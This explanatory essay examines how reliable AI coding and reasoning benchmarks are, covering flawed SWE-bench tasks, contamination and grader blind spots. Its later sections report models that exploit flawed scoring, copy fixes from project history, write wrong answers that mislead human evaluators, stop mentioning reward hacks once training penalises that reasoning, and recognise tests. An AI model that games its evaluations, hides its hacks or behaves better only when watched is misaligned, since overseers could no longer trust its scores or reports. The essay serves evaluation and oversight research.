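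By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

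The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that were hardest for o3, and so most likely to be flawed, but people sometimes repeat it as if it applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description. A model could solve the problem correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

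In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three problems with the same function. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three. Models often fixed only the described problem and failed.

Flaws of these two kinds lower scores, but *contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, raises them. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project the task came from, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous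 six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact change to a line of code from only the task's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed some in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this. The published examples show that all three models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI didn't report how much this raised their scores.

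Chen, Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026). They disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing the bugs or the code's behaviour. They reworded the task descriptions, reordered and rewrote parts of the code, and replaced familiar names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Four models' scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

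The disguise might simply have made the code harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues also disguised tasks written after the models' release, and the scores on those tasks held up. This is good evidence that familiarity had raised the scores on Verified, though the newer tasks came from a different benchmark and three of the four models were small, cheap versions. Some of the lost points may reflect knowledge of how Django works, which would also help a real user of Django.

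Some tasks in the original SWE-bench contain their own answers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check, which found that the issue's text or comments already contained the solution for about a third of successful patches.

Contamination especially helps a model on flawed tasks, because a model that has memorized the developers' fix can supply the names and extra features that the tests require. Suppose model A solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones, while model B solves 90% of the sound tasks and has memorized enough to pass half of the flawed ones. If 16.4% of the tasks are flawed, A scores 79% and B scores 83%, even though B is worse at programming.

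Two months after OpenAI's report, Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the apparent ceiling. It reached 93.9% on Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a discussion of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. Even if it solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered flawed. It may have remembered the fixes or inferred from the surrounding code what the tests required. *Section 6*, an online summary of part of the same system card, reports that the model's gains persisted after Anthropic removed the tasks the model had probably memorised. If Anthropic's filter caught most of the memorised tasks, this is evidence against memory as the main explanation.

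### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. At first, it was much harder than Verified. Scale Labs, part of the company that built Pro, reported that GPT-5 scored 23.3% on it when most top models were scoring over 70% on Verified. Eight months later, the best score on Pro was 80.3%.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, examined these and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the real share could be higher.

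As in Verified, the flaws included overly strict tests and missing requirements. Some descriptions were misleading, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had reported similar problems the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. Its author used Claude to help audit 100 random tasks. In one, a test applied an operator meaning "is not one of" to the number 3 and a list that didn't contain 3. The test expected false, so a model could pass only by implementing the operator incorrectly.

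That post reports lenient tests more often than any other flaw, while OpenAI's engineers named them as the main problem for only 9.4% of the benchmark. The difference may come from how the reviewers chose which tasks to read. OpenAI's filter used models' failures, among other things, and its audit of Verified covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. A search that starts from failures tends to miss wrong solutions that pass.

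If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore includes at least ten points from broken tasks, and more if the model failed any sound ones. The minimum is about eight points using the agents' count of broken tasks and about 14 using the engineers' count.

By the engineers' count, lenient tests could account for at most 9.4 of the 14 points. The remaining points must have come from tasks that were broken mainly in other ways, where a model had to match something the description left out or got wrong. A skilful model can sometimes do this by studying the rest of the code, but it could also remember the answer or look it up. CAIS found that some test set-ups left the project's history in place, so a model could search it for the real fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular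 AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions in this way.

Most of these problems concern the top of the scale and don't rule out real progress. The best score rose by 57 points. Even if the first model failed every broken task and the last one passed them all, broken tasks would explain only 30 to 34 of that. Models must have gained at least 23 points on sound tasks, although they may have copied or remembered some of those solutions.

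### Flawed questions and the last few failures

A benchmark with some flawed questions can work well for years. Suppose 5% of its questions are flawed and every model fails them. If a model fails a fraction e of the sound questions, the flawed ones make up 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95e) of all its failures. As e falls toward zero, this share approaches 100%.

| Sound questions failed | Score | Failures due to flawed questions |
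|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 72% |
| 0.5% | 94.5% | 91% |

From the second row to the third, the model's real failure rate falls to a fifth of its previous value, and its score rises by 7.6 points. From the third row to the fourth, the rate falls to a quarter, but the score rises by only 1.4 points. A developer who read the last model's failures would spend nine-tenths of the time on the benchmark's mistakes, and might reasonably conclude that the rest were the benchmark's mistakes too.

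Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether that conclusion held for 15 older benchmarks considered saturated. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong reference answers and removed questions that were ambiguous or impossible. One flawed maths problem began with ten stalls of cows and then divided some new cows among "the twenty stalls".

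Vendrow and colleagues found that flawed questions caused more than half of the models' failures on most of the benchmarks they checked. They estimated that about 5% of the questions were flawed in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems on which the best models scored about 95%. Yet on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model answered every question correctly. In one question, somebody stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out badly because "it got full of ink". Most of the models thought that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. The models date from January 2025 and newer ones may do better, but at the time people were dismissing real failures on very easy questions as noise.

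Errors in a benchmark's answer key can also favour one kind of model over another. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the test images of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image recognition, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. For example, a photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical. With the new labels, scores rose by 5% to 6% for language models that can read images, but by at most 1.2% for models trained on labelled images. This is probably because the models trained on labelled images had learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes, from its training images. The old labels had therefore understated how well the language models performed relative to these models.

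### When saturation means mastery

Models may also tie near the top because they can all do the task. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral in itself, and a problem only if it doesn't reflect mastery. If five models pass nearly all of a sound benchmark, it has served its purpose. For example, a developer who wants a model that can do school arithmetic doesn't need an arithmetic test to separate models that all pass it.

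A leaderboard looks the same whether the models have mastered the task or the benchmark has lost the resolution to separate them. One way to tell which has happened is to read the remaining failures. If all of them come from flaws in the benchmark, that is evidence of mastery. If some are real model errors, as Vendrow and colleagues found, the models still have something to learn that the scores obscured. Reading only the failures misses questions where the models agree with a wrong answer, so engineers should also read a sample of the passes.

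A second check is to test models on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* did this with GSM1k, a new set of questions matched to GSM8K in difficulty and number of steps. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8%, and several model families showed signs of overfitting to the old questions, but many of the leading models showed little sign of it. Their high GSM8K scores mostly reflected real ability, even though it was reasonable to suspect contamination.

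Even if a model answers all the cleaned and fresh questions correctly, the number of questions limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. By the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 300 representative questions is compatible with a failure rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a homework helper but far too high for software that issues prescriptions.

Few leaderboards publish enough to make these checks possible. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that each leaderboard should come with audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful when scores are near the ceiling. In the earlier example, model A would score 95% and model B 90% on the cleaner subset, which reverses their order.

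Doing well on a benchmark also doesn't mean a model will do well on harder tasks of the same general kind. When most top models scored over 70% on Verified, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on Pro. Broken tasks explain only part of that gap. If 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and GPT-5 passed only sound ones, it solved a third of the sound tasks.

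## Do stronger models make errors that existing graders miss?

A benchmark score also depends on the grader, and a grader that worked well for one generation of models may work badly for the next. People often say that stronger models make subtler errors, which can mean three things, any of which would lower the number of failures a test finds. The models may err less often, in which case the lower number is good news. Their errors may occur on rarer inputs, in which case testers need more inputs or different ones. Or each error may be harder to recognise, in which case more inputs won't help much, because the grader will pass many of the wrong answers.

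These claims also need different evidence. Researchers can show that a model makes errors less often by comparing failure rates on the same representative tasks, using a grader they trust. To show that errors have moved to rarer inputs, they also need to know how often users send each kind of input. To show that errors are harder to recognise, they need the same graders to judge wrong answers from a weaker and a stronger model under the same conditions.

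### Fewer errors, but not only on rare inputs

There is good evidence that stronger models make fewer errors on the tasks that benchmarks cover. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the best score on sound tasks rose by at least 23 points in eight months.

A model can also decline to answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They sorted the responses into correct answers, incorrect answers and avoidance, which included refusals and replies that did not address the question. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than versions without that training. They also gave more incorrect answers, because they avoided far fewer questions.

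The claim about rarer inputs has weaker support. Zhou and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that people find harder, but also found very few areas where a model could be trusted with easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Models that could add 50-digit numbers sometimes failed at sums like 3913 + 92.

Difficult questions can be common, and Zhou and colleagues did not know how often users send each kind of prompt. Their geography test comes closest to measuring rarity, because they ranked its questions by how well known the cities were. The models did worse on obscure cities, but GPT and LLaMA models also made mistakes about famous ones. All these models date from 2020 to 2023, and newer ones are probably much better at such questions. To find out whether the newer models' remaining errors are on rare inputs, a developer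 would have to sample real requests and compare failure rates for common and uncommon kinds.

### How a wrong answer passes an automatic grader

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems that was once the standard coding benchmark. One problem asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT gave a wrong answer that works like this shorter version:

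```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The function sorts the shared elements correctly but then converts them back into a set, which does not preserve their order. It still passes the first two tests in the table, which come from HumanEval.

| First list | Second list | Correct answer | Function's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
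| [4, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] | [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

It passes them by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots, so the numbers 0 to 7 come out in order, but 8 goes into the first slot.

The third test comes from *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), in which Liu, Xia and colleagues built EvalPlus, a tool to strengthen such benchmarks. They had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs for each problem, then altered these automatically, which raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. A model's answer passed if it gave the same outputs as a reference solution. They first had to repair 18 of the reference solutions, including one that rejected 31 December as a date because its programmer had left out a pair of brackets.

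With the extra tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it with the extra tests. These models are long out of date, but their scores can show whether stronger models' errors were harder to detect with the original tests. The last two columns of the next table are calculated from the published scores and assume that the extended tests are always right.

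| Model | Score, original tests | Score, extended tests | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 7.9% | 6.7% | 15% | 1% |
| CodeGen-16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 19% | 8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 18% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 13% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |

The original tests detected 99% of GPT-Neo's wrong answers but only about half of those from GPT-4, the stronger model. However, an answer that passed those tests was about equally likely to be wrong whichever of the two models wrote it. This likelihood varied more among the other models in the study, with no clear trend.

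As with the faults left after testing, the average error becomes harder to detect because most of the easy ones are gone, even if no kind of error has itself become harder to detect. GPT-4 also had more undetected wrong answers in total, about 12 per 100 problems compared with one for GPT-Neo, because a wrong program usually has to be nearly right to pass. This number must eventually fall as models improve, since a model that solved every problem would have no wrong answers.

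Researchers have since found the same weakness in SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches written by a GPT-4 agent, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. This exposed 169 wrong patches that had passed on Verified, and it changed 11 of the 45 places on the Verified leaderboard.

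The rise from 7.8% to the one-fifth found in *SWE-ABS* doesn't show that newer models write subtler bugs, because the studies used different methods to find wrong patches.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

Tests check what a program does, but the people who maintain a project also care about how it is written. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 problems. The agents used five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. The maintainers decided whether they would merge it into the project and, if not, gave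 their main reason.

Because maintainers' decisions are partly subjective, METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches by models as often as good patches by people.

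On average, about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21% of the attempts, or 31% after the correction. The corrected gap is 24 percentage points, so a little under half of the passing patches would not be merged (METR says "roughly half"). The correction uses a rate of 68%, which was measured on only 47 patches and could easily be ten points too high or too low. The gap could therefore be anywhere from about 20 to 29 points, and METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

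The maintainers rejected some of these patches for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, failures the tests should have detected. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. The share of passing patches that did the wrong thing must therefore be smaller than the headline figure.

It is unclear whether the gap is larger for newer models. METR estimated that it grew by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so the trend was not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap appeared to grow in two of the three projects, Sphinx and pytest, and to shrink in scikit-learn.

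Even if the increase were reliable, it would not show that newer patches were harder to judge, because the share of attempts that passed the tests also roughly doubled over the period, from about 32% to 66%. If the maintainers had rejected the same proportion of every model's passing patches, the gap would still have grown by about 12 percentage points a year, slightly more than METR found.

The reasons for rejection don't suggest a steady move towards more serious hidden errors either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem than its predecessor did. With Claude Opus 4, however, many attempts went from failing the tests to being rejected only for poor code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on code quality.

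METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about quality. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison. The study's newest model is also more than a year old.

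METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, it found an exception in only one of 27 problems. OpenAI's audit suggests that correct patches fail more often than that, at least on the hardest problems. Still, METR got similar results when it corrected for the exceptions it had found.

### What people miss

Most people who rate AI answers know less about the subject than a maintainer knows about their project. Zhou and colleagues asked participants, mostly non-experts, to mark model responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, on easy questions as well as hard ones. They were reliable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer takes little effort.

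This shows that people miss many errors, but not that a stronger model's wrong answers are more convincing than a weaker model's. Newer models did clearly give plausible wrong answers where older models gave refusals or irrelevant replies, which anyone can recognise.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge small models' answers from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually by using an automatic score that imitates people's ratings. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test.

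To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers given before training and 65% of those given after. When the automatic score came from general chat ratings instead of ratings for this task, the share rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

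After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Wrong programs from before the training typically failed the first of these tests, while some from after it passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier version passed 58.3%, yet evaluators found it easier to reject.

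This is strong evidence that errors can become harder for people to recognise, but the models had hardly become better at the tasks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The cause therefore seems to be what the training rewarded rather than greater ability. Something similar may happen when models serve as graders. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives one commentator's impression, not based on measurement, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

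More recent studies help explain which errors people miss. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent, well-organised answers made evaluators more trusting. They skimmed, filled gaps in the argument themselves and had trouble noticing contradictions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) put deliberate errors into chains of reasoning and found that missing steps were the hardest for both people and models to detect. Depending on the model, AI graders detected 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. To notice an omission, a reader has to work out what should have been there.

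If stronger models make fewer contradictions but just as many omissions, a grader that detects contradictions more reliably than omissions will detect a smaller share of their errors. Suppose a grader detects 90% of contradictions and 50% of omissions. If a weak model makes 80 contradictions and 20 omissions, the grader detects 82 of the 100 errors. If a stronger model makes eight contradictions and 20 omissions, the grader detects about 17 of the 28 errors, or 61%. However, it misses only about 11 errors instead of 18.

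### Do models make the same mistakes as their graders?

Developers increasingly use language models as graders because people are slow and expensive. If a grader works out its own answer and compares it with the one being graded, it passes a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. A grader that answers 90% of four-option questions correctly would pass about 3% of another model's wrong answers if the two models' errors were independent, because it has a 10% chance of being wrong and then a one-in-three chance of choosing the same wrong option. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, the grader could pass far more wrong answers with the same 90% accuracy.

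Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore compare the agreement they observe, A, with the agreement they would expect by chance, E:

CAPA = (A − E)/(1 − E).

A is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. E is the same probability for two imaginary models that have the same accuracies as the real ones but make independent errors, spread evenly over the wrong options. If the real models put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the correct option and each question has k options, E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

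E is about 81.3% for two models that each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. The table assumes that each model always puts all its probability on one option.

| Where the two models go wrong | A | CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, same wrong options | 100% | 1.00 |
| Same questions, different wrong options | 90% | 0.46 |
| Different questions | 80% | −0.07 |

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, as measured by CAPA.

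In another experiment, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%).

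The bias was generally weaker in better judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was 0.65 for the smallest Llama judge and 0.35 for the newest. Stronger models may therefore make mistakes that are more alike and still be better graders.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend with a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same developer also shared more errors. In a much smaller test, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to some of the hardest questions.

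Less worrying explanations could account for at least part of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* notes that some wrong answers are closer to being right, so better models may tend to choose them. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because if two models both give the true answer and the key is wrong, the measure counts a shared error. Such mistakes probably had little effect on the results for the 130 models, which failed many sound questions, but they could have a large effect when models score near a benchmark's maximum. Goel and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to measure similarity, and they did not show that similarity itself causes a judge's bias.

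A grader can run code or look up a source instead of relying on its own answer, but it may still have trouble with long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong. The best result was 63.2% on short scientific tasks and 26.8% on long software tasks. When the models were asked only whether an agent had failed, some raised many false alarms and others missed real failures.

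The two sets of tasks differed in more than length. Still, people give longer tasks to stronger models, and that alone could make errors harder to find, even if stronger models make the same kinds of mistakes as weaker ones.

Graders are improving too. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI observed that better models had made benchmark flaws easier to find. However, its AI agents named lenient tests as the main problem less than half as often as its engineers did.

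### Some models guess and others decline

A model's failures are easier to handle if it declines to answer than if it gives a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions that models did not answer correctly and measured the share that received a wrong answer rather than being avoided. This share rose as models became larger. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses much the same measure in AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and calls it the hallucination rate.

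Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

The effort settings differ, so small differences between these figures may not mean much, but a range from 4% to 59% among leading models is hard to explain by capability alone. GPT-6.2 Astra answers a larger share of questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, yet it guesses far more often than the Gemini models. A model can also have a low rate without being strong. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B.

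Training is the most likely explanation for most of the difference. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers had usually penalised answers that hedged or sounded uncertain. The trend they found towards guessing may therefore reflect that training, and it need not continue.

The difference matters to anyone who has to check the answers. If two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and one guesses wrong on 59% of the rest while the other guesses wrong on 4%, the first gives wrong answers to about 24% of all questions and the second to fewer than 2%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would score both models at 60%.

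## What happens when a model is trained against a test or recognises it?

When a conventional program fails a test, its developers change the code. The new code runs the same way in a test as in use unless somebody has written it to do otherwise, as Volkswagen's engineers did with software that cut a diesel car's emissions during official tests. With a language model, developers can use the test results directly in training, which adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, although nobody designed it to.

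Training a model against a test can lower the test's sensitivity as well as its yield, and so can the model recognising the test. A model that has learned to hide a failure, or that avoids it only in tests, may fail its users as often as before even though the test detects the failure less often.

### Training against the sign of a failure

Testers often detect a failure through some sign of it, such as a remark in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Suppose a model takes an improper shortcut on a fraction θ of tasks and mentions it in a fraction s of those cases. A monitor that looks for these remarks will flag a fraction θs of tasks. If developers penalise the model for every flag, training can reduce the penalty by lowering θ, as they intend, or by lowering s. Halving either one halves the number of flags. If shortcuts also earn a higher score, the model does best by continuing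 to take them without mentioning them.

Google found this pattern in a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. A penalty for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, had accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

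A rough calculation of what happened to the hacks themselves assumes that their number rose by 26%, the same increase as in the signs of hacking in the solutions.

| For every 100 hacks at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. A monitor that caught every mention would have detected 64% of hacks, down from 89%, while someone tracking only the vocabulary would have seen a 61% improvement.

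The number of hacks the model mentioned fell by only about 10% in this calculation, much less than the vocabulary did. Perhaps the model described each hack more briefly, or wrote less about hacks it considered but did not carry out. Either way, the word count overstated the change even in what the model disclosed.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the amount of talk about hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from a single pair of small runs. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway, since models often get better at exploiting a flawed score during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model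 writes in its reasoning.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when developers don't train against it. The model's reasoning didn't mention 11.2% of its hacks at the start of the run, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already warned that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. But if developers don't train against the reasoning, they at least avoid giving the model a direct incentive to leave things out.

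The same problem can arise with any grader that developers use in training. The small models studied by Wen and colleagues, for instance, learned to write wrong answers that human evaluators accepted. Training against a failure signal is still one of the main ways to make models better, and it works well when the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop failing. But the signal alone can't show afterwards whether the model has stopped failing, so developers need another measure that they kept out of training. At Google, the features of the solutions served this purpose.

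### Can models tell that they are being tested?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus was asked to find a sentence hidden in a long text, and it wrote that somebody might have put the sentence there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models classify each one by answering up to five questions about it. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination would score 1. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers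 did better than its predecessors.

When these models judge whether a conversation is a test, they respond partly to features that have little to do with testing. In one experiment, every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than real conversations with other models. The identity of the model that wrote the conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings, when ideally it would explain none.

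A similar problem affects smaller open models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether 37 of them could tell tests from real requests, and 24 did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. The best score fell to 0.622 on a second set of prompts, which included real requests laid out like benchmark questions and test questions written in a casual style. Some models that had seemed to recognise tests now did no better than chance, because they had been treating anything that looked like a benchmark as a test.

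Some evidence suggests that models distinguish tests from deployment internally as well as in their answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six open models, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7.

These studies measure an ability that a model might have but never use. Evidence about what models do unprompted comes mostly from their written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within months.

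The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports the highest figure. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend when it has an opportunity to do something else. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

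The 96% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model has the same thought in ordinary use. If it also suspected a test in 96% of real sessions, its suspicion would give it little basis for behaving differently during tests. The model may also consider that it is being tested without believing it. A test loses sensitivity when the model is more likely to suspect testing during tests than in ordinary use and behaves better because of that suspicion.

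### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Tests can lose much of their power to find failures if a model recognises them and behaves better when it does. Suppose a model fails in 1% of real uses, recognises 90% of tests, and never fails in a test it recognises. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, and a thousand tests have about a 37% chance of finding no failures, compared with about one in 23,000 if the model behaved the same in tests as in use. The 3/n bound doesn't apply, because it assumes that tests resemble use. If the model recognised every test, testing would never reveal the failure.

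The evidence on whether models behave like this is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added remark about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests without a remark, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The models may have become more cautious when anything in the prompt suggested that their answer mattered, rather than behaving better because they were being observed.

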